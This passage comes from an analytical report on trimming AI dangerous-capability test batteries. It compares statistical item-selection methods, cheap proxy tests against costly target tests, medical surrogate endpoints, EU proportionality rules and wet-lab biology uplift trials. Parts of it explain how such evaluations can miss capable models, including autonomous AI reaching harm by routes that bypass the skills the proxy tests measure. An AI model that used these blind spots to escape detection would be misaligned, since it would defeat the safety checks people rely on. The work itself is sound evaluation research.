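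An evaluator can also predict each test from all the others at once. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) does this for benchmarks of AI that operates in the physical world, after comparing them in pairs. On the invented table, a linear regression on B and C explains 71% of the variance in E. It doesn't explain the rest because it adds the effects of B and C, whereas E requires both. It predicts 0.79 for a model that passes both, 0.43 for one that passes only B, 0.14 for only C and −0.21 for neither. If the evaluator treats any value above 0.5 as a pass, these predictions are right for all eight models. Someone who uses regression on pass-or-fail results should therefore count the wrong predictions as well as the variance explained.

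A statistical model with a single ability fails for a different reason. It assumes that B and C provide no further information about E once the ability is fixed. In the one-parameter version, the ability estimate depends only on the number of passes. Models 6 and 7 each pass three of tests A to D, so they get the same estimate from those tests and the same predicted chance of passing E. But model 6 passes E and model 7 fails it.

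The two-parameter version could separate the two models by giving B more weight than D. But the only models that pass E are the two with the most passes overall, so E would get a very steep curve. E would look excellent for separating strong models from the rest, and an evaluator who ranked tests by information would keep it.

Formal concept analysis finds the redundancy because it compares E with combinations of tests instead of with one test at a time. But the match depends on only two models, and adding the ninth model described earlier eliminated it.

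### Two noisy tests of one ability

In the reverse case, item response theory finds an overlap that formal concept analysis can't. Suppose that a battery has 20 short hacking exercises, all measuring the same ability with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0. An evaluator runs them on 40 models whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution. For any two exercises, the expected results are:

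| | Pass exercise 2 | Fail exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass exercise 1 | 14 models | 6 models |
| Fail exercise 1 | 6 models | 14 models |

The rule that passing exercise 1 implies passing exercise 2 has six exceptions and a confidence of 70%. The chance that 40 models would show no exception is about 0.1%. Formal concept analysis would almost certainly find nothing to remove and would produce a huge lattice whose structure was mostly due to chance.

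The pairwise correlation of just 0.39 doesn't help here either. Factor analysis of all 20 exercises, however, would show one dominant ability, because the largest eigenvalue would be about 8.5 and the others about 0.6. The evaluator could then use item response theory to calculate how many exercises are enough. For an average model, the standard error of the estimated ability is 0.22 with 20 exercises, 0.23 with 19 and 0.32 with ten. If an error of 0.32 is acceptable, the evaluator can drop any ten.

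Formal concept analysis works best when tests combine distinct skills and each result is reliable, for instance because the evaluator has repeated every test several times. Item response theory works best when many noisy items measure the same thing and there are enough models to calibrate them.

### Tests that no model has passed

Suppose the invented battery also includes a test G, an attack on a network with active defenders, and all eight models fail it. Most statistical methods discard such a test before analysis, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with items that showed no variation.

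Spagliardi and colleagues removed every item whose variance across models was 0.01 or less. With the numbers of models in their study, this removes only items on which every model had the same result. In a table of 99 or more models, the same cut-off would also remove an item that only one model passed, and that pass could be the most important result in the table for a warning system.

Methods that favour items with varied results have the same blind spot. Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, score each item by the variance of models' results on it, so an item that every model fails scores zero. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, leave out items with unanimous results when they fit their statistical model, and predict that any new model will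 get the same result on those items as all the earlier ones. This prediction is usually right, but the method can never predict a first success.

Formal concept analysis keeps G in the table but can classify it as reducible by accident. With all eight models present, G is not reducible, because no model passes it, while model 8 passes every other test and therefore any combination of them. If model 8 is removed, the only model that passes D is model 7, which fails B. No model then passes both B and D, just as no model passes G, so G becomes reducible to B and D.

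The match is meaningless because the rule "B and D → G" has no supporting models. An evaluator who relied on the rule would wrongly credit model 8 with passing G. Missing a model that can pass G would be worse. B tests biology, which is irrelevant to breaking into a network, so the first model able to pass G might well be a hacking specialist that fails B. Without G in the battery, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that this model couldn't pass G.

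Tests like G may matter most for detecting danger. In Bova and colleagues' theoretical model, only tests between the threshold and a system's true level help to detect a crossing, and often no earlier AI model has passed those tests. Evaluators should therefore keep a test that no AI model has passed if a first pass would change the decision, even though its results don't vary and even if an implication with no supporting models makes it look redundant.

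There are still two good reasons to drop such a test. A fault may make it impossible, which evaluators can check by having a human expert complete it or by running a known solution. Or an easier test may always trigger the same safeguards first, so a pass on the harder one changes nothing. Evaluators can also make the test more informative by recording partial progress, such as the number of steps a model completes in a 32-step attack. The results then vary between models long before any of them succeeds.

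### Four other ways to choose items

Several methods select items without estimating an ability or without results from earlier models. Their authors developed them mostly for general benchmarks.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) picks representative items using results from at least ten earlier models. For every pair of items, it calculates how strongly the models' confidence in the correct answers is correlated. It then groups strongly correlated items, keeps the most central item in each group, and weights it by the group's size. On six language-classification tasks, the method used ten models to choose the items and then ranked 77 other models or prompts. Averaged over tests of 1 to 30 items, the rank correlation with the full results was about 0.61, compared with 0.53 for random items. With larger sets, the method can do worse than random selection. It also predicts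 poorly for models that behave unlike the earlier ones.

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) selects the items on which models disagree most. It measures disagreement by averaging the models' probabilities for each answer option, calculating the uncertainty of that average, and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models. The result is high when models are each confident but choose different answers. A second program then predicts a new model's full score from its whole pattern of answers to the selected items. With 100 MMLU questions, the typical error was 1.07 percentage points, compared with 3.45 for the plain score on 100 random questions. The method needs probabilities for a fixed set of answer options, so it can't be used on most agent tasks without being adapted.

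Cost-aware selection ranks items by information per expected token. Krumdick and colleagues tested it on 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They used 55 models for fitting and predicted the scores of the other ten on 112 tasks that those ten had not taken. To bring the typical error below 7 percentage points, the ordinary version needed 141,000 tokens and the cost-aware version needed 22,000, about 85% fewer. Unlike the other three methods, this one estimates latent abilities. It also needs past results. Choosing the items with the fewest expected tokens worked poorly because many of them provided too little information.

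*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) selects items without using past results, so it could be applied to a new test that no model has taken, and it wouldn't exclude an item just because every model fails it. GPT-4o rated every item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. Items with similar ratings were grouped, and one was chosen from each group. With 143 of the 28,659 questions in a set of six general benchmarks, the typical error was 2.9 points. The method's weakness is that models may not perform similarly on items with similar ratings. On science questions, its average error was 11.1 points, about twice that of a method based on item response theory, although it did better in mathematics. The science set was small, so these error estimates are noisy, but they give biology evaluators a reason for caution.

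### Where the gains come from

Much of DISCO's advantage comes from how it predicts scores rather than which questions it selects. When Rubinstein and colleagues predicted scores from the pattern of answers to 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions, the error fell from 3.45 to 1.81 points, about two thirds of the full improvement to 1.07.

The method also needs results from many earlier models. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.99 with 382 models for fitting, 0.84 with 30 and 0.65 with three. Ranking models by their plain score on random questions gave a correlation of 0.92, which is better than the method did with 30 models. Few dangerous-capability tests have results for more than 30 models.

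The best method varies from one safety test to the next. Spagliardi and colleagues adapted Anchor Points and DISCO to pass-or-fail results. With 78 WMDP-Bio questions, agreement with the full test's ranking was 0.86 for Anchor Points, the same as for random selection, and 0.81 for DISCO. With 51 questions from Anthropic Red Team, a refusal test, agreement was 0.91 for DISCO and 0.77 for Anchor Points. Evaluators can't know beforehand which method will work best, so they have to compare them on models that weren't used to select the questions.

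Grouping questions by their text is a poor substitute for grouping them by past results. In a small experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the average error in predicted scores was 0.035 when they grouped questions by earlier models' results and 0.210 when they grouped them by the meaning of the text. Vivek and colleagues found that models' results on high-school physics questions often resembled their results in other subjects more than their results in college physics. Tests that look alike to a biologist may therefore not be redundant for AI models, and tests that look different may be.

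The invented battery (without G) shows how the two selection ideas differ. DISCO adapted to pass-or-fail results would choose B and C first, because their pass rates are closest to 50%. But it scores each test separately, so it gives A and F the same score and doesn't detect that they are duplicates. Anchor Points with four representatives would group A with F and B with E, and leave C and D on their own. B and E represent their pair equally well. If the program picks B, the selected tests are the same four kinds that formal concept analysis keeps. If it picks E, the evaluator can no longer see that model 5 can troubleshoot a protocol.

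The table compares the main methods. The entries on noise follow from how each method works.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Tolerance of noise | What it treats as redundant | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal concept analysis | Pass or fail for every model and test | Recorded results are correct, and new models follow the same rules | Very low | A test whose result follows exactly from others | No figure for AI tests; a rule with two supporting models could fail 78% of the time |
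| Item response theory | Item results, ideally from hundreds of models | One or a few abilities explain the results | High, with enough models | An item that adds little information at the abilities of interest | About 2 points with 100 MMLU questions |
| Factor analysis | Test scores from dozens of models or more | Abilities add up to produce scores | Moderate | Tests that mostly reflect the same factor | 23% of variance unexplained by three factors on eight safety tests |
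| Anchor Points | Item results from at least ten models | Items that move together will continue to do so | Moderate | Items in the same cluster | Rank agreement of 0.86 with 78 WMDP-Bio questions |
| DISCO | Answer probabilities, preferably from 100 or more models | Past disagreement identifies useful items | Moderate | Items on which models agree | 1.1 points with 100 MMLU questions |
| Cost-aware selection | Item results and token counts from 55 models | Tasks share a few abilities | High, with enough models | Items with little information per token | 7 points on 112 other tasks, with 22,000 tokens |
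| Scales++ | The items and a language model to rate them | Similar demands lead to similar results | Unaffected by errors in past results, but sensitive to poor ratings | Items with similar demands | 2.9 points with 143 general questions |

The error figures come from different tests and models, so they don't show which method is most accurate. Only the WMDP-Bio figure concerns dangerous capabilities.

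### A procedure for reducing a battery

The following procedure is a synthesis of the methods described so far, not an established protocol.

1. State the decision that the battery informs, the models it will apply to, and the results that would change the decision.
2. Protect every test that could change the decision by itself, including tests that no model has passed. Statistical redundancy alone is not enough to drop these.
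3. Clean the response matrix. Repeat doubtful runs, record refusals separately from failures, and check the answer keys of items that strong models fail and weak models pass.
4. Shorten long question sets if they cost enough to matter. With a few dozen models, take a random sample from each subject and level of difficulty. With hundreds of models, compare this sample with items chosen by item response theory or DISCO.
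5. Search the unprotected tests for duplicates and implications. Ignore rules with few supporting models, and look for a reason why each remaining rule should hold.
6. Use factor analysis, or a regression of each test on the others, to find overlaps that noise has hidden from the previous step.
7. Among tests that overlap, drop the ones that save the most money, then test the smaller battery on the newest and strongest models, none of which should have played a part in the earlier steps. Count how often the decision would have been wrong.
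8. Run the dropped tests on an occasional new model, and restore a test if its results no longer follow from the others.

Suppose safeguards depend on D (the network attack) and E (biology design). Both are then protected, although E is reducible. The evaluator can drop F, which duplicates A, but this saves little because F is a cheap quiz. To save more, the evaluator can keep D and E but skip them for models that fail a prerequisite. Designing something biological plausibly requires being able to troubleshoot a protocol (B), so the evaluator runs E only on the three models that pass B. Similarly, they run D only on the five models that pass C (the short hacking exercises). The two expensive tests then take eight runs instead of 16.

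Requiring a pass on A before running D would save one more run, but a model specialized in hacking could fail A, a biology quiz, and still pass D. Each rule for skipping E or D is based on only two models, so the evaluator should still sometimes run E on a model that fails B, and D on a model that fails C.

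## When a cheap test can stand in for a costly one

An evaluator who runs the biology design test (E) only on models that pass the protocol troubleshooting test (B) is using B as a proxy for E. This is safe if every model that can pass E can also pass B, even if many models that pass B would fail E.

### Ruling a capability out or in

Suppose that a model has a capability if it would pass the target test. A cheap test can then support two different claims:

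- It can rule the capability out if passing it is necessary for passing the target test. A fail on the cheap test then implies a fail on the target test.
- It can rule the capability in if passing it is sufficient for passing the target test. A pass on the cheap test then implies a pass on the target test.

Passing a test of one skill can be necessary for a long task without being sufficient, since the task requires other skills too. Success in a short attempt at a simulated network attack is sufficient but not necessary to show that a model can break in, so a model that succeeds within 2 million tokens doesn't need a longer run. Failure is only weak evidence that the model can't break in, because a larger token budget can raise the success rate a great deal, as in AISI's example of an increase from 5% to 30%.

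### The argument from failed tests to safety

Developers rely on ruling out when they argue that a model is safe because it failed their dangerous-capability tests, an argument Clymer and colleagues described. Barnett and Thiergart list the premises of this argument in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

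1. The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Success at the proxy tasks is necessary for success at the dangerous task.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities, so a fail means that it can't do the task.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar argument for hacking. In its example, the danger is that a model helps someone without cybersecurity expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in the field. The proxy tasks are exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The pass mark depends on how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The developer then has to show that a model scoring below the pass mark does not pose this danger.

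Both papers use "proxy" for a safe task that stands in for real harm. Replacing the target test with a cheaper one adds a second inference, from the cheaper test to the target test, which needs its own version of premises 2 and 3. Suppose the target test detects 95% of the models that could cause the harm, and 95% of those also pass the cheap test. An evaluator who runs the target test only on models that pass the cheap one will detect about 90% of the models that could cause the harm.

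Premise 3 also affects the price of the cheap test. Goemans and colleagues say that the most demanding standard involves giving the model tools, training it further on the task, and revising the prompts until more effort brings little improvement. A quiz that costs cents to run could cost far more with this preparation, although evaluators can reuse some of the work on other tests.

### Routes that avoid the proxy skill

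Barnett and Thiergart object that AI systems acting on their own might cause harm in "inhuman ways" that don't require the skills the proxy tasks measure. For instance, evaluators might assume that breaking into a network requires reverse-engineering its software, but a model could get in by trying thousands of leaked passwords. Cui and colleagues' mathematics results give this worry some support, since a language model's correct answer was almost no evidence that it could also do the prerequisites.

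Barnett and Thiergart accept that premise 2 may be defensible when the danger is a person misusing the model. Evaluators can study what such a person would need, as long as they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. But Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the premise for AI systems acting autonomously.

Goemans and colleagues reply that developers should test the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Expert judgement and experiments with people can support the choice of tasks. Since nobody can list every kind of attack in advance, developers should also watch for new attacks after release and have a plan for taking the model offline.

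The first reply assumes that routes that are easy for people are also easy for models, which the objection disputes. Monitoring avoids this assumption, but it detects a problem only once the model is in use. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could spread faster than developers can respond, that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can effectively recall an open model.

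Their template covers AI that assists human attackers, and in 2024 they described attacks by autonomous AI as speculative. Since then, OpenAI has concluded that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. Developers of models that can do this can no longer defend premise 2 by considering only what a human attacker would need.

### Screening in two stages

Goemans and colleagues also note that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities instead. Two rates do this for a cheap test:

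- Sensitivity is the share of capable models that pass the cheap test. It is 100% if passing is strictly necessary for the capability.
- Specificity is the share of other models that fail the cheap test. It is 100% if passing is strictly sufficient.

Suppose a developer has 100 model versions, of which 10 have the capability. The cheap test costs $1,000 per version and the target test $100,000. The developer runs the cheap test on every version and the target test only on those that pass. The table compares two cheap tests, each with a specificity of 0.70, assuming the target test is always correct.

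| | Target test only | Cheap test first, sensitivity 0.95 | Cheap test first, sensitivity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable versions that pass the cheap test | – | 9.5 | 8 |
| Other versions that pass the cheap test | – | 27 | 27 |
| Runs of the target test | 100 | 36.5 | 35 |
| Total cost | $10m | $3.75m | $3.6m |
| Capable versions missed, on average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The less sensitive test saves $6.4 million instead of $6.25 million, but it misses four times as many capable versions. In general, for N versions of which a share π are capable, with costs c for the cheap test and C for the target test,

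cost = N[c + C(π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity))]

missed versions = Nπ(1 − sensitivity).

When most versions lack the capability, the cost depends mainly on specificity. Raising specificity from 0.70 to 0.90 while keeping sensitivity at 0.95 would cut the total to $1.95 million without adding any misses. Lowering sensitivity saves only $100,000, the cost of one run of the target test, for each additional capable version missed. A developer should therefore set a minimum sensitivity first and then look for savings among the tests that meet it.

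The second stage only identifies false alarms and can't recover capable versions missed in the first. If the developer skipped the target test and put safeguards on every version that passed the more sensitive cheap test, it would spend $100,000 on testing and still miss 0.5 capable versions on average, but 27 versions would have safeguards they don't need. Running the target test to avoid this costs $3.65 million, or about $135,000 for each of those versions, so it is worth running for this decision only if unnecessary safeguards cost more than that per version.

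Developers have to estimate the sensitivity from models that have taken both tests. Suppose all of the first ten capable models pass the cheap test. This would happen 60% of the time if the sensitivity were 0.95, but also 11% of the time if it were 0.80. By the formula used earlier for implications, ten passes are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 0.74.

Running the scheme doesn't correct the estimate, because versions that fail the cheap test never take the target test. For $1 million, the developer could run the target test on ten randomly chosen versions that failed the cheap test. If the sensitivity is 0.80, this would find a missed version only a little over a quarter of the time.

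The average number of misses can also be misleading if the capable versions are closely related. If all ten come from one base model, the cheap test might catch them all or miss them all. A 5% chance of missing all ten together gives the same average of 0.5 misses as an independent 5% chance of missing each one, but it makes missing all ten far more likely.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

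Evaluators often report how strongly two tests correlate instead of how many capable models one of them would miss. Suppose that scores on both tests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The danger threshold is a score of 2 on the target test, which about 2.3% of models exceed.

A model that scores 1.5 on the proxy has an expected target score of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. The threshold is 1.49 of these standard deviations above the expected score, so about 7% of models with this proxy score are over it and therefore dangerous.

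How many dangerous models the proxy misses depends on the score at which the evaluator decides to run the target test.

| Proxy score that triggers the target test | Models that take the target test | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 1% |

The correlation is 0.9 in every row. Setting the proxy's pass mark at the danger threshold misses two in five dangerous models. With a much lower pass mark, the proxy misses almost none, and most models can still skip the target test. These figures assume that the normal distribution holds for the highest scores, where evaluators have the fewest models to check it.

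*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a statistical standard for safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones in uplift trials. Before applying results from a safe task to a dangerous one, researchers would show that the safe task predicts results on similar tasks. The paper gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a strong enough prediction. R² is the share of the variance in one result that another explains, and "out-of-sample" means that researchers calculate it on data they didn't use to fit the model. A prediction could meet this threshold and still leave almost three quarters of the variance unexplained.

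In the normal example, an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, an evaluator would have to run the target test on nearly half of all models to detect 90% of the dangerous ones, compared with about 7% of models at a correlation of 0.9. The paper's appendix sets an even lower standard, a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the safe task and uplift on the dangerous one. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, and an evaluator would then have to run the target test on almost three quarters of all models to detect 90% of the dangerous ones.

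The appendix justifies its figure by the standards of behavioural science, where weak predictors are common. That standard might help researchers decide which proxies to study further, but it is too weak to justify dropping a target test, especially since missing a dangerous model is, according to the same paper, worse than a false alarm. A standard for dropping tests should state the largest share of dangerous models that a proxy may miss at a given pass mark.

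The paper also suggests estimating a proxy's validity from how similar the two tasks are. Experts would rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as the expertise and tools it requires, and a formula would convert the similarity into a probability that the proxy meets the minimum correlation. In an invented biosecurity example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%. But the formula gives 68% even when the similarity is zero, so most of the 88% comes from the assumed starting value. The paper presents the formula as an example that still needs testing against real results.

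Those results are scarce. The paper lists nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, and four of them give no uplift figure. The uplift ratio, which divides people's performance with AI by their performance without it, also varies between trials. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but a later card gives 1.5 for the same model. If repeated trials differ this much, noise in the target test limits the R² that even an excellent proxy could reach.

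### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a drug by its effect on a laboratory measurement instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. They call the measurement a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement for which finding no difference between treatments is valid evidence that they don't differ on the true endpoint.

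Let x be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. In simplified form, Prentice's two main criteria are

P(T | S, x) = P(T | S) and P(T | S) ≠ P(T).

The first condition means that researchers who know the surrogate learn nothing more about the outcome from also knowing the treatment. Any effect of the treatment on the outcome must therefore go through the surrogate. The second condition means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome, which researchers can show with a correlation.

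Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Their best-known example is ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. US regulators approved drugs that suppressed the arrhythmia for use in severe cases, and more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them.

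A trial then gave two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, or a placebo to patients who had survived a heart attack and whose arrhythmia the drugs could suppress. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate and more than doubled the death rate, so they must have harmed patients in a way the heartbeat measurement didn't capture.

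For AI models, the treatment is whatever changes a model, such as extra training or new tools. The surrogate is the cheap test, and the true endpoint is the target test. Prentice's first criterion requires that models with the same score on the cheap test have the same chance of passing the target test, regardless of how their developers built them. Evaluators can check this by predicting the target result from the cheap score, then adding the training method as a second predictor. If adding it improves the prediction, the criterion fails. With few models, however, evaluators could easily miss a real effect of the training method.

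Fleming and DeMets describe several ways in which surrogates fail, and two have clear counterparts in AI. A drug may affect the surrogate but not the other causes of the disease. Similarly, training a model on quiz questions may raise its quiz score without making it better at biology design, which produces a false alarm. A drug may also affect patients by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate, just as a new software tool may make a model better at design without raising its quiz score. In that case, the result is a miss, because the quiz doesn't detect the improvement.

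Prentice emphasises that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a quiz that predicts which of several differently sized models can do biology design may not predict how extra training changes one model's ability to do it. Evaluators would need to know whether changes that raise the quiz score also raise the target score, and by how much.

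Later statisticians studied this by comparing a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true endpoint across many trials. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this approach to evaluating systems built on language models.

Fleming and DeMets consider surrogates useful in early trials that screen for promising drugs, but rarely adequate in the large trials that decide whether a drug works. Two-stage testing of AI models is similar, but wrongly failing the screen has different consequences. A drug that fails an early trial is usually dropped, so patients may lose a useful treatment. If a cheap test misses a dangerous capability, the AI model may go straight to release and cause harm.

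### Whether the burden is justified

Even a target test that no cheap proxy can replace may cost more than its results are worth. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, address this question in the journal *Science*. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators' demands to be proportionate, which means that an evaluation must pass three steps:

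- Suitable: it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. It should be realistic, rigorous, sensitive to differences in performance, and specific to the risk in question. (These uses of "sensitive" and "specific" differ from the two screening rates.)
- Necessary: no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time, and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
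- Balanced: the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit, given the model's risk and the developer's resources.

Proxies matter legally at the second step because a regulator could not justify demanding the target test if a cheap test were as informative. But one evaluation may be more informative than another in some respects and less informative in others. Mougan and colleagues say that where the evidence is incomplete, regulators have to judge whether the remaining differences matter.

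Three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws illustrate the steps. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and shows the model a section of code with a deliberately inserted flaw. BountyBench is more realistic and covers more kinds of tasks, but it takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can pass the necessity step, because none of them can be matched in effectiveness by another at a lower burden.

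For the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the other tests only if there are signs of higher risk. They consider a fail informative and a pass only a weak sign of danger. There is good reason to think that nearly any model capable of the real task would pass, because the test is an easier version of it. A model that can't exploit a flaw after being shown the relevant code is unlikely to find and exploit a similar flaw unaided. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a quiz about hacking. But inserted flaws may differ from real ones, and Mougan and colleagues don't estimate how many capable models would fail HonestCyberEval.

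The two cheap tests in the screening example show what balancing involves. Both could count as necessary, since one costs less and the other misses fewer capable versions. A regulator would have to decide whether saving $150,000, a trivial sum for a large developer, justifies missing 1.5 more capable versions on average. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle in EU law favours further testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They leave open how to measure the information an evaluation provides and how to weigh it against the burden.

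## Do cheap tests track costly ones in biology and cybersecurity?

In biology, the cheap tests are written questions, and the costly ones have people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this laboratory kind. In cybersecurity, evaluators can compare results on short hacking exercises with results on AISI's simulated networks. Both comparisons rest on very few models.

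### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had almost no laboratory experience and received no technical guidance, so they had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

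The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker. Together they model the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

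Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The difference in cell culture is statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly, and AI may have affected who kept attending.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks (the other two were pipetting and measuring RNA) in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through.

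### What the written tests had suggested

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. In its original study, the best model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own specialties (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). The evaluation non-profit METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of the experts.

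Many people expected such scores to carry over to the laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Hong and colleagues give the forecast for the core tasks as 27% with AI and 12% without. Both figures were too high, and the expected gap did not appear.

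A high score on the written tests was therefore weak evidence that a model could help a novice in the lab. A low score could still have helped rule this out, since a model that can't answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to help a novice fix one. METR notes that developers relied on low scores in this way until models began to outscore experts. Now nearly every strong model passes, including models that may give novices little practical help, so the tests have lost most of their specificity.

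The trial can't show whether models that score higher on written tests help more in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on VCT and on tests of protocols and DNA cloning, and participants switched between them as they liked, so the trial provides only one data point for correlating written scores with laboratory results. A trial that gave one group a weak model and another group a strong one would provide two data points.

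### Bad advice and unpractised hands

A written test of an AI model doesn't measure how well a person can question the model and use its answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI help scored 28% on VCT, while newer models working alone scored 55% to 61%. So even on a written test, novices got much less out of AI than the models' own scores would suggest. AI still helped novices a lot. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which it made them 4.16 times as accurate as internet-only controls across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

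The format of the questions also inflates the models' scores. *LABBench2* (2026), a revision of a set of biology research tasks, requires models to give open-ended answers and to find or read the relevant files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older version, depending on the model.

It is tempting to put the rest of the gap down to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice. There is some evidence for this in the trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But a reanalysis in November 2026 found that bad advice played a large part. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. (They work with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed VCT, and the research organisation RAND.)

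Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

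The success rate at the bench was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). At the 41% rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded if all had started with a workable plan. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better at the practical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with vague questions. Their work suggests that evaluators could build a better cheap test by using a costly trial to find the step where AI advice fails, then putting novices' own questions about that step to each new model. Unlike VCT, this test would not assume that the person asking already knows the technical terms, but it would still cover only the part of the work done on a computer.

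Using a robot for the lab work removes the novice's lack of manual practice as an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on digital laboratory tasks, such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested beat the median expert, and that in three laboratory checks, scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble the intended DNA. The checks covered no other model. The novices in the trial also had access to o4-mini, so the same written ability can help someone with a suitable robot more than someone working by hand, and a cheap test that predicts one result may not predict the other.

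### A smaller trial, and what remains unknown about newer models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's benefit.

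The pilot revealed a failure that a text-only test would miss. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 and text.

Neither trial provides much evidence about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues' participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The best VCT scores have since risen by more than ten points. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by November 2026, so the claim that newer models would help novices more rests on written tests and transcripts.

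The trial also does not show that the older models were harmless. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but observed much lower rates. At those rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

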